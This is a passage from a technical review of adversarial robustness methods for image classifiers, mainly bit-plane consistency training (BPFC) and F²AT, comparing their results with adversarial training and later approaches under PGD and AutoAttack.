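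Addepalli and colleagues say that the number of discarded planes, k, can be chosen based on the attack budget. They use 5 for CIFAR-10 (a budget of 8 levels), 6 for Fashion-MNIST (about 26 levels) and 7 for MNIST (about 77 levels). Half a bin is then 16 levels on CIFAR-10, which is twice the budget, but 64 levels on MNIST, which is less than the budget, so they do not keep a fixed ratio of bin size to budget.

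BPFC never trains on adversarial examples but uses them to choose the final network. During the last 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues attack a separate validation set with iterated FGSM and keep the version of the network that best resists the attack.

### The Lipschitz argument

Addepalli and colleagues explain BPFC's robustness through the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the scores can change around an image. It is the largest value of

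‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over all nearby images x′. If this constant is small, no small change to the image can move the scores far.

Their argument covers only networks whose cross-entropy is below some threshold. Among these, training aims to minimize the penalty ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖². Dividing the penalty by ‖x − q(x)‖² gives the square of the ratio above, with the coarse copy q(x) as x′. This divisor, averaged over the random noise, is roughly the same for every image, so dividing by it hardly affects which network is best. They conclude that minimizing the penalty is equivalent to minimizing the local Lipschitz constant.

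The last step is too strong because the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all directions, whereas the penalty measures the slope towards one random copy at a time. A small penalty shows that the network is flat in the sampled directions, but an attacker looks for the steepest direction.

Consider a linear score with 3,072 weights, all of size m. If the coarse copy's errors are independent from pixel to pixel, most of them cancel, and the score typically changes by about 10.3 · √3072 · m ≈ 570m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 8 in the harmful direction changes the score by 8 · 3072 · m ≈ 24,600m, which is 43 times as much, even though the attacked image is closer to the original than the coarse copy is.

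The penalty still helps in this example. The typical change is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, so training that reduces the typical change also reduces that length and the attacker's effect. In a deep network, the penalty may not reduce the attacker's effect, because the output can change little towards nearly all coarse copies but sharply towards a few adversarial examples. A random step in 3,072 dimensions has, on average, only 1/3072 of its squared length along any one direction, so a single direction in which the output changes sharply adds little to the penalty.

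A small Lipschitz constant alone does not make a network robust. Dividing all of a network's scores by ten divides its Lipschitz constant by ten but leaves every label and every adversarial example unchanged. An image is protected when the scores change slowly relative to the true label's lead over the other labels. The cross-entropy term discourages shrinking the scores, because confident predictions need large score differences, but by the end of training the penalty has 729 times its starting weight.

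The distance between an image and its coarse copy also varies from image to image. A plain grey area of value 112 lies in the middle of its bin, so the copy is identical there and the penalty imposes no constraint. In an area of value 126, the pixels become 112 or 144. These differences average out in a varied photograph, but they might not in one that is mostly clear sky.

The argument therefore plausibly explains why BPFC would improve robustness, but less than training against the worst perturbation PGD can find.

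### Results against PGD

The CIFAR-10 tests use ResNet-18 networks and allow perturbations of up to 8/255. The table compares BPFC with ordinary training, Mixup (which trains on blends of two images), and three kinds of adversarial training. The regularized single-step version is FGSM training with an added penalty against gradient masking. Accuracies are percentages, and times are for a single Nvidia Titan X graphics card.

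| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 1,000 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixup | 90.3 | 27.4 | 0.0 | – |
| FGSM training | 92.9 | 96.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Regularized single-step training | 82.3 | 55.0 | 45.8 | 127.2 |
| PGD training | 82.7 | 54.6 | 47.0 | 257.8 |
| BPFC | 82.4 | 50.1 | 34.4 | 69.4 |

BPFC raised robust accuracy from zero to 34.4% without using attacks during training. PGD training reached 47.0% robust accuracy with nearly the same clean accuracy, but took 3.7 times as long. BPFC is fast because it needs only one extra pass through the network for each image. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images but had zero accuracy under PGD, a pattern typical of masked gradients.

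The gap in robustness was similar on Fashion-MNIST and smaller on MNIST:

| Dataset and budget | BPFC, clean | BPFC, PGD | PGD training, clean | PGD training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 87.2% | 67.7% | 87.5% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.1% | 85.7% | 99.3% | 94.1% |

The time saved was larger. An epoch on MNIST took 14.0 seconds with BPFC and 199.2 seconds with PGD training.

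The main paper reports ImageNet accuracies of 32.91% for BPFC and 43.43% for PGD training under a targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong label chosen at random. This is much harder than producing any wrong label. On CIFAR-10, BPFC kept 63.1% accuracy under attacks with random targets, but 34.4% under untargeted attacks. In the supplement's untargeted ImageNet tests, BPFC kept 12.82% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, and PGD training kept 19.06%. Their clean accuracies were 40.82% and 47.91%. BPFC was worse on both measures, although Addepalli and colleagues had mostly reused their CIFAR-10 settings and say that tuning could improve the result.

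BPFC did better under attacks that minimize the Euclidean size of a perturbation instead of limiting the change to each pixel. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average perturbation size of 0.804 to fool the BPFC network on every CIFAR-10 test image, and 0.697 to fool the PGD-trained network. This fits the linear example, in which the penalty acts on the Euclidean length of the weights, and that length determines the effect of the worst perturbation of a given Euclidean size. But PGD training did better on Fashion-MNIST (2.142 against 1.789), and the two methods were almost equal on MNIST.

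BPFC's lead was much larger under DeepFool, at 2.755 against 1.098, but this result doesn't measure the network's robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack had fooled the same BPFC network with perturbations less than a third as large, so DeepFool evidently missed many smaller ones.

### How much the bit planes contribute

Two simpler versions of BPFC show which parts of the method matter. One uses plain quantization without the noise. The other skips quantization and compares each image with a copy that has random noise of up to 8 levels added to each pixel.

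| Copy used in the penalty | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, then quantization (BPFC) | 82.4% | 35.7% | 34.4% |
| Quantization only | 82.6% | 31.6% | 30.1% |
| Noise only | 82.6% | 33.3% | 31.9% |

Training with random noise alone gave 31.9 points of robust accuracy, compared with 34.4 for BPFC. Most of the gain therefore comes from teaching the network to give similar outputs for slightly different images, which does not require bit planes. Addepalli and colleagues reply that such noise also lowers the importance of the low bits. This is true, since random changes of up to 8 levels nearly erase each of the four lowest planes, but it means that bit planes are a way to describe the result rather than a necessary part of the method.

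They also expected quantization to have its own advantage, because its correlated errors resemble an adversarial perturbation more than independent noise does. But quantization alone did worse than noise alone.

The comparison may even favor the full method. If pixel values are evenly spread, noise of up to 8 levels has a typical size of 4.6 levels, less than half the 10.3 of BPFC's coarse copies. Noise of up to about 18 levels would match BPFC in size, and testing it would show whether the remaining 2.5 points come from quantization or from a larger perturbation. Repeating the training several times would also help, because the published figures don't show how much the results vary between runs.

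### Testing for masked gradients

A third variant, which measures the penalty as a sum of absolute differences between scores (the ℓ1 norm) instead of a sum of squares, only appeared to improve on BPFC. Its accuracy was 92.1% on clean images, almost ten points above BPFC's, and 35.9% under 1,000 steps of PGD, slightly above BPFC's.

Random restarts revealed the problem. In this test, an evaluator runs PGD many times from different starting points and counts an image as robust only if every run fails. Extra runs add little when the loss is smooth, because most end in similar places, but on a jagged loss they get stuck in different places, so each new start may succeed where the others failed. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts cut the ℓ1 variant's accuracy from 37.5% to 24.8%. BPFC's own accuracy fell only from 35.6% to 34.9% over 1,000 restarts.

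Increasing PGD from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the ℓ1 variant's robust accuracy by 10.9 points and BPFC's by only 1.3. A 20-step evaluation alone would have put the variant's robust accuracy at 46.8%, close to that of PGD training, with far better clean accuracy than PGD training.

BPFC was less stable on MNIST, where 1,000 restarts lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 79.9%. PGD training lost 2.3 points in the same test.

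Addepalli and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks, which maximize

a · CE(f(x), y) + b · ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖² − c · ‖x − q(x)‖².

The first term is what PGD normally maximizes. The second favours images that violate the consistency BPFC is meant to enforce. The third favours images close to their own coarse copies, where the training put little constraint on the network. The table gives Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results after 50 steps.

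| Attack | a | b | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34.68% |
| With the consistency term | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34.52% |
| With the closeness term | 1 | 0 | 1 | 34.89% |
| With a stronger closeness term | 1 | 0 | 10 | 39.60% |
| With both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 34.52% |
| Consistency term alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 34.41% |
| Consistency term alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 59.16% |

None of these attacks was meaningfully stronger than ordinary PGD. But the last two rows can't both be right, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so doubling the weight of the only term should change nothing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, changing b this way made almost no difference, and the consistency term alone was much weaker than PGD. On CIFAR-10, the results for b = 0.1 and b = 10 nearly match those of attacks that include cross-entropy with the same b. Those runs may have included cross-entropy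 by mistake, in which case 59.16% is the true result for the consistency term alone. Such a mistake would undermine the claim that the consistency term can replace cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, but not the finding that adding the term to PGD gains almost nothing.

BPFC also passed the other checks that Athalye and colleagues had recommended. Multi-step attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and a large enough budget brought accuracy to zero. Every image that survived PGD with 100 restarts also survived 100,000 random perturbations. A further test with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, was too weak to add much evidence. It left BPFC at 70.5% accuracy after five steps, but it also left the PGD-trained network at 70.8%, far above that network's 47% under PGD.

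### Independent evaluations

All the adaptive attacks use cross-entropy or BPFC's own penalty. An alternative is the margin loss, which measures how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the true class. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), which shares several authors with BPFC, found that the margin loss makes stronger attacks than cross-entropy. AutoAttack is therefore an obvious next test for BPFC, but no one appears to have published the result.

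*Guided Adversarial Attack* gives AutoAttack results for what appear to be the BPFC paper's comparison networks, since the clean and PGD accuracies match to within rounding. Their accuracy was only two or three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Other training methods lost much more. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, reports a nine-point gap for a new form of single-step adversarial training.

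| Training method (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.96% | 44.57% |
| Regularized single-step training | 45.79% | 43.72% |
| Single-step training with guided attacks | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| Single-step training, 2025 method | 51.31% | 42.43% |

If BPFC lost two to nine points, it would keep 25% to 32%. That is only a rough guess, because all four methods in the table train on adversarial examples and BPFC doesn't.

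Methods that train without adversarial examples have done worse. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) introduced JARN, which trains a network so that the gradient of its loss resembles the input image. It reported 93.9% clean accuracy and 15.5% under its strongest PGD attack. Sarkar, Gali and colleagues (2021), in *Get Fooled for the Right Reason*, list an accuracy of 0.26% under AutoAttack. They label that row as a version of JARN combined with adversarial training, but the PGD figures in it belong to plain JARN, so the 0.26% probably does too.

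Guided Complement Entropy (GCE), which changes only the training loss, did no better. In Carlini and colleagues' benchmark, AI agents try to break published defences, and one agent cut GCE's accuracy from 99.6% to 0.6%.

BPFC may be more robust than JARN, because JARN's accuracy was still falling quickly as PGD took more steps, from 50.0% to 27.6% to 15.5%, whereas BPFC's had levelled off. Even so, *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) groups BPFC with JARN and GCE as methods that don't withstand a wide range of attacks. That paper comes from the same institute as BPFC but gives no new measurement of it.

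The developers note on their code page, val-iisc's *Bit Plane Feature Consistency Regularizer*, that adaptive attacks had broken earlier attempts to achieve robustness without adversarial examples. They also published their trained networks, so running AutoAttack on BPFC should take little work.

### Later training without adversarial examples

The most convincing successor penalizes the slope in the worst direction instead of a random one. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓL. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest possible rise is

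ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients. A network trained to keep this quantity small should resist small attacks, and computing it takes only clean images.

The idea is older than BPFC. Differentiating the gradient again during training takes a lot of computation, so *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimated the gradient penalty from differences between nearby points. Training on ImageNet then took 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than ordinary training. Most researchers still considered gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training.

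*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) traced much of the weakness to the networks' activation functions. The common ReLU function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. This jump causes problems when training penalizes slopes, because training then has to calculate how the slope itself changes. Smooth alternatives such as GeLU avoid the jump. The table gives the paper's ResNet-50 results on ImageNet as clean accuracy / accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

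| Activation function | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 / 6.82 | 59.46 / 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 / 30.00 | 59.34 / 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 / 30.58 | 60.58 / 33.40 |

Changing the activation function added about 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one or two with adversarial training. On a Swin Transformer, a more modern network, the penalty gave 77.78% clean and 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 77.20% and 56.12% for adversarial training. A training step took 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training. Both were slower than ordinary training, which took 0.75 seconds per step, so the penalty still made each step about 2.5 times as long.

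This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for BPFC. The test uses AutoAttack on a hard dataset, and the gap to adversarial training is under five points, although the gap grows at larger budgets. The result also supports the criticism of BPFC's Lipschitz argument, since a penalty aimed at the worst direction did almost as well as adversarial training. BPFC doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, which may explain why it works on ordinary ResNets.

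Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on image edges. Training a network to have such gradients, without limiting their size, gave 35.02% robust accuracy. A coarse copy with three planes keeps strong edges and loses faint texture, so BPFC might work partly the same way, but this remains to be tested.

Nayak and colleagues keep BPFC's basic idea but replace the coarse copy with a blurred one, which fits the evidence from human vision better. They first train a teacher network on ordinary images, then train a student network, given only blurred versions, to match the teacher's outputs. They increase the blur as the student improves.

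One test of this training used few-shot learning, in which a network must learn new classes from a handful of examples. With five classes and one example of each, the network's accuracy on a version of CIFAR was 65.03% on clean images, 60.55% under the PGD attack and 62.05% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network scored 68.40% on clean images and almost zero under both attacks.

These figures may overstate the system's robustness. AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, so accuracy should seldom be higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, yet it was in nearly every comparison reported. The system also blurs the test images and combines several predictions, and the attacks may not have accounted for this. The main version also adapts itself to the unlabelled test images before classifying them. Without that step, accuracy under PGD fell to 41.55%.

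In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024) add random noise to clean images, randomly switch off some of the network's features, and train the remaining features to match a typical pattern for the true class. On CIFAR-10 they report 88.64% accuracy on clean images and at least 62.84% under AutoPGD, an improved form of PGD. Standard PGD training on the same kind of network reached 87.24% and 50.31%. Other methods that use only clean images scored below 30% under the same attack.

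It would be surprising if training on random noise prepared a network for attacks better than training on attacks, especially since noise gave only 31.9% in BPFC's tests. The feature matching may explain the difference, but so could masked gradients. All eight attacks in the main comparison follow the network's gradients, so the results can't rule out masking. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would be a better test.

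Sarkar and colleagues train a network to base its decisions on the same pixels as a teacher network. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.63% clean accuracy and 54.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with training that takes 10% to 20% as long as adversarial training. Their method only partly avoids adversarial training. In its second phase, they compute how the pixels would have to change to raise the loss, as an attack does, and train the network to confine those changes to the object.

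Faster adversarial training has removed much of BPFC's main advantage. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) uses single-step attacks that start from perturbations found earlier in training, and adds a penalty that keeps the network's function smooth. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 81.72% clean accuracy and 49.00% under AutoAttack after 73 minutes. At 69.4 seconds per epoch, BPFC's 100 epochs take about 116 minutes, though the hardware may differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. BPFC's accuracy under attack was also lower, at 34.4%, even though it was measured with a weaker test.

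Unlike BPFC, single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly ends up withstanding only single-step attacks. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization*, one older single-step method peaked at 37.07% accuracy under AutoAttack but fell to zero by the end of training. Newer single-step methods, such as ZeroGrad, largely prevent this. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 43.48% under AutoAttack for ZeroGrad and 46.95% for training with ten steps of PGD.

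BPFC is therefore no longer competitive on CIFAR-10, even if AutoAttack would not lower its score. Larger networks are even further ahead, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists one with 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. BPFC's consistency penalty is still simple and takes little compute. Qian and colleagues later combined bit planes with adversarial examples in F²AT.

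## Adversarial training that separates high and low planes

Unlike BPFC, Feature-Focusing Adversarial Training (F²AT) trains on adversarial examples. It splits each one into high and low planes and adds two terms to the training loss, both meant to make the network rely on the high planes. F²AT does this splitting only during training, so, as with BPFC, it can't mask the trained network's gradients.

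### Slicing an attacked image

F²AT was motivated by the textures that Qian and colleagues saw in the low planes of attacked images. Small changes to pixel values produce these textures. For example, a flat grey area with the value 176 (10110000) is blank in planes 0 to 3. If PGD lowers one pixel by 3 and raises its neighbour by 5, they become 173 (10101101) and 181 (10110101). Planes 0, 2 and 3 now contain specks, while planes 5, 6 and 7 are unchanged. The effect is easiest to see in smooth areas, because the low planes of detailed areas already look noisy.

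F²AT writes an attacked image X′ as the sum of two parts:

X′ = X_nat + X_pert.

The "natural" part X_nat contains the K highest planes, and the "perturbed" part X_pert contains the rest. Qian and colleagues set K to 2, so the natural part holds planes 7 and 6, and each of its colour channels can only take the values 0, 64, 128 and 192. The perturbed part holds the other six planes, including plane 5, which Addepalli and colleagues consider important for interpreting a picture.

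The names describe an intention more than a clean separation. Carries move some of the attack into the high planes, as when an attacker lowers a pixel from 130 to 122:

| | Whole pixel | Natural part | Perturbed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 130 | 128 | 2 |
| Attacked | 122 | 64 | 58 |
| Change | −8 | −64 | +56 |

With two planes kept and a budget of 8, about 19% of pixel values are close enough to a boundary for an attack to push them across it. Qian and colleagues found that the natural parts of clean and attacked images differed less when K was smaller, as expected with fewer boundaries.

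### The two added losses

The first added loss uses the mutual information between the network's features and each part of the image, which measures how much the features help predict that part. If the features record only whether a scene is bright or dark, their mutual information is high with plane 7 and close to zero with plane 0.

Let E(X′) be the features that the network extracts from the whole attacked image. Qian and colleagues first tried a weighted sum of the features' mutual information with the two parts. The estimate for the natural part was much larger, and the two estimates tended to rise and fall together, so changing the weight had little effect. They replaced the sum with the pattern-dependent loss, which is the average of

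−I(X_nat; E(X′)) / τ + log Σ exp(I(X_pert⁽ⁱ⁾; E(X′)) / τ),

where i runs over a random set of attacked images. The first term rewards features that reveal the natural part, and the second penalizes features that reveal the perturbed parts.

Suppose the natural part scores 0.5 and two perturbed parts score 0.3 and 0.1. With the temperature τ at 0.07, the loss is −7.14 + 4.34 = −2.80, and 95% of the penalty's effect acts on the perturbed part that scores 0.3. With τ at 1, the loss is 0.40, and that part receives 55% of the penalty's effect while the other receives 45%.

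Qian and colleagues say that lowering τ makes the network focus more on the natural part. In the formula, however, the reward and the penalty each have a total strength of 1/τ, so lowering τ strengthens both equally. It also concentrates the penalty on the perturbed parts with the highest scores.

Mutual information is also a property of a population of images, so the terms for individual images must be scores from some estimator. The published algorithm doesn't specify which estimator, which makes the method harder to reproduce.

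The second added loss concerns the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another. The network classifies the natural part by itself and produces a score h for each class. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest wrong score. Qian and colleagues first used a version that is zero whenever the true class scores highest. Networks trained with it did well under PGD but poorly under Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, perhaps because they had overfitted to weak attacks. The final version, the soft natural-margin loss, is the average of

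−h_y + (1/υ) · log Σ υ · exp(h_j),

where y is the true class and j runs over the wrong ones. The logarithm acts as a smooth maximum of the wrong scores. The setting υ normally controls how closely it follows the largest one, but at the chosen value of 0.995 it has almost no effect.

If the scores are 3.0 for cat (the true class), 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for bird, the smooth maximum of the wrong scores is about 2.2 and the loss is −0.8. With υ at 1, the loss is exactly the negative logarithm of the odds that the network gives to "cat". Cross-entropy flattens out once the network is confident, but this loss keeps falling at the same rate as the logarithm of the odds rises.

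As with BPFC's penalty, a network can lower this loss by rescaling its scores without moving the boundary. For example, doubling all three scores gives a loss of about −1.95.

The total loss is

L = L_ce + α · L_pd + γ · L_mg,

where L_ce is the cross-entropy on attacked images, L_pd the pattern-dependent loss and L_mg the soft natural-margin loss. With α and γ at zero, F²AT becomes standard adversarial training.

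| Setting | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2 | Number of high planes in the natural part |
| α | 0.1 | Weight of the pattern-dependent loss |
| τ | 0.07 | Strength of that loss and how sharply it targets the highest scores |
| γ | 1 | Weight of the natural-margin loss |
| υ | 0.995 | Shape of the smooth maximum |

The weight α has to be small. When Qian and colleagues set it to 1, the pattern-dependent loss became much larger than the other two late in training, which could stop the network from converging or leave it with poor accuracy.

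### Splitting mutual information in two

Qian and colleagues justify treating the two parts separately with an approximation. Writing F′ for the features E(X′), they claim that

I(X′; F′) ≈ I(X_nat; F′) + I(X_pert; F′).

The exact identity has a further term, −I(X_nat; X_pert; F′). This three-way information is positive when both parts reveal the same thing about the features, and negative when the features depend on the two parts in combination. The approximation holds only if this term is close to zero. Qian and colleagues correctly show that two other terms in their starting formula cancel, because the two parts together contain exactly the same information as X′, but their argument about the three-way term is much weaker.

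Their proof gives only an upper bound, so the three-way term could still be far below zero. Suppose a single pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 255, and only plane 7 is in the natural part. Let the feature be 1 if the pixel is mid-grey (64 to 191) and 0 otherwise. Plane 7 alone gives no information about this feature, since half of the dark values and half of the bright ones are mid-grey. The seven lower planes alone give none either, but all eight planes together determine the feature completely. The true mutual information is therefore 1 bit, while the two separate terms sum to 0, so the three-way term is −1.

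The proof also assumes that the features reveal almost nothing about the perturbed part, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. One line replaces the uncertainty about the low planes, given the high planes and the features, with the uncertainty about the high planes, given the low planes and the features. The inequality in that line holds only if, given the features alone, the high planes are at least as uncertain as the low ones. The opposite is far more likely, because the two high planes are orderly and the six low planes are noisy.

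The theory gives little reason to expect F²AT to work, so the case for it depends on the experiments. It could still work, because a training loss can be effective without a valid proof and the pattern-dependent loss is calculated without the approximation.

### Results against other adversarial training

Qian and colleagues compared F²AT with standard adversarial training and three variants of it, TRADES, MART and SEAT. The TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus β times the difference between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images, so β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images. SEAT averages the network's parameters during training.

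The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. Accuracies are percentages, and ± shows the spread over runs with different random seeds.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.61 ± 0.04 | 46.67 ± 0.03 | 44.56 ± 2.04 |
| TRADES | 85.45 ± 0.12 | 51.89 ± 2.00 | 50.16 ± 1.77 |
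| MART | 83.70 ± 0.24 | 53.96 ± 0.09 | 49.44 ± 0.03 |
| SEAT | 84.35 ± 0.30 | 52.73 ± 0.12 | 50.05 ± 0.05 |
| F²AT | 85.64 ± 0.13 | 54.32 ± 1.22 | 50.53 ± 0.07 |

F²AT has the highest average in every column, but its lead over TRADES shrinks from 2.4 points under PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, well within TRADES's spread of 1.77. F²AT's spread drops from 1.22 points under PGD to 0.07 under AutoAttack, which is odd because results under the two attacks usually rise and fall together from run to run.

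The lead is larger on harder datasets. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. All the figures below are for AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Standard | TRADES | MART | SEAT | F²AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.93 | 46.06 | 46.18 | 45.39 | 46.54 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 21.01 | 25.96 | 25.74 | 26.17 | 26.91 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.32 | 21.96 | 21.81 | 22.49 | 23.24 ± 0.13 |
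| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 9.37 | 8.26 | 10.39 | 11.37 | 13.13 ± 0.79 |

The Tiny-ImageNet result is the most favourable to F²AT. F²AT's clean accuracy there was 40.54%, more than four points above the next best, so it didn't gain robustness by giving up accuracy. However, TRADES did worse than standard adversarial training on this dataset, which suggests that the settings used for TRADES may not have suited the dataset.

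At the larger attack budget of 16/255, F²AT's accuracy under PGD fell below that of TRADES and MART. One possible reason is that doubling the budget doubles the share of pixel values whose top two bits can change, from 19% to 37.5%, but no experiment isolates this cause. The test used only ten PGD steps of about 1.8 levels each, barely enough to cover a budget of 16 levels, so a stronger attack might change the ranking.

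Attacks transferred from an adversarially trained VGG-16 did much less damage than white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are not masked. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, F²AT kept 74.3% accuracy under transferred PGD, against 74.0% for TRADES. Qian and colleagues don't report an attack aimed at F²AT's own losses, but F²AT has no slicing step, so this omission matters less than it would for a defence that rounds its inputs.

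A more serious problem is that other researchers have obtained much better results from the same baselines. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports 55.19 ± 0.23% under AutoAttack for a well-tuned version of TRADES on WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network, which is almost five points above F²AT with clean accuracy only 1.3 points lower. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95 ± 0.54% for ordinary training with ten PGD steps on the smaller PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Qian and colleagues got 42.93% from their standard baseline and 46.54% from F²AT, so better tuning of the baseline could account for the whole gain on that network.

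Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a 2020 method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, is also ahead. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists it at 50.09% on PreActResNet-18, nearly the same as F²AT's result on the much larger WRN-34-10.

F²AT still performs comparably to some recent additions to adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports 49.73% accuracy under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 for one of them, FTA2C, from 2026. Differences of a point or two between papers are weak evidence that one loss is better, because training schedules and the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the loss.

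### How much slicing contributes

Changing K is the most direct test of whether bit planes matter. At K = 8 there is no slicing. The natural part is the whole attacked image and the perturbed part is blank, so it has no mutual information with anything. Qian and colleagues report these percentages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| High planes in the natural part (K) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
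|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.40 | 49.77 | 46.18 |
| 4 | 81.66 | 49.71 | 45.73 |
| 6 | 81.81 | 49.59 | 45.92 |
| 8 (no slicing) | 80.73 | 50.34 | 46.66 |

The version without slicing was the most robust under both attacks. Slicing at K = 2 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point and raised clean accuracy by 1.67 points, so at best it trades some robustness for clean accuracy.

Even that benefit is uncertain. In the main results, the same network with K = 2 had a clean accuracy of 80.56%, compared with 82.40% here. This gap is larger than the one between K = 2 and K = 8. Accuracy varied by only 0.24 points between seeds in the main results, so something besides chance may have changed between the experiments.

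Qian and colleagues also removed parts of the method from WRN-34-10. The table gives the resulting change in percentage points.

| Change to F²AT | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural-margin loss (γ = 0) | −1.20 | −1.71 | −0.96 |
| No pattern-dependent loss (α = 0) | −1.20 | −1.71 | −0.99 |
| α = 0, and clean images replace the natural parts in the margin loss | −1.80 | −2.26 | – |

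The first two rows share two of their three figures, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figures are correct, either loss alone keeps about five of the six points that F²AT gained over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, so the two losses would have largely the same effect.

Most of the drop in the last row comes from removing the pattern-dependent loss, which the second row already measures. Replacing natural parts with clean images lowers clean accuracy by only a further 0.60 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.55, so the last row is weaker evidence that natural patterns matter than Qian and colleagues suggest. The replacement also changes two things at once, since the clean image has all eight planes and no attack. The K = 8 result separates these changes because its margin loss uses the full attacked image, and this version was slightly more robust than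 slicing.

In a further experiment, networks with no adversarial training labelled at most 0.01% of the PGD images correctly, but did much better when they received only the natural parts. The attacks hadn't accounted for the slicing, so this result repeats what earlier tests of truncation had found and doesn't explain why F²AT works. Most of F²AT's gain appears to come from the extra losses, not the bit planes.

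### The strongest current classifiers

The highest robust accuracies come from more data, larger networks and longer training. On CIFAR-10, the most important change has been training on artificial images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can generate millions of new examples of the ten classes.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts and qualities of generated data, then fitted a formula that predicts the loss:

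L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The fit suggested that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their training data. A WRN-94-16 trained according to the fit's recommendations reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Its training used the TRADES loss and 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one.

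Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised this to 75.28% without retraining the network. For each channel of features, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. They then replaced every feature value a within a set distance of the mean:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ s · σ, and a otherwise,

where s sets the width of the band. This resembles the wide bin around zero in JPEG 2000, since it erases small changes to the most common values. It is also the closest thing to truncation in any of the record holders.

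MeanSparse masks gradients to some extent, because the output is constant inside the band. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and report that an adaptive attack slightly reduced the gain, but black-box tests still showed an improvement. MeanSparse didn't give the expected robustness to networks that hadn't been adversarially trained.

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues came within a third of a point of that record with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, they trained a ViT-L/2 with TRADES and 50 million generated images, and it reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack.

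The training data made a large difference in their tests on a smaller transformer. With only real CIFAR-10 images, it scored 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When nine in ten training images were generated, it scored 94.4% and 73.8%. Tripling the number of epochs to 6,000 also raised the smaller network's AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%, a slightly larger gain than from switching to the larger network at the original training length.

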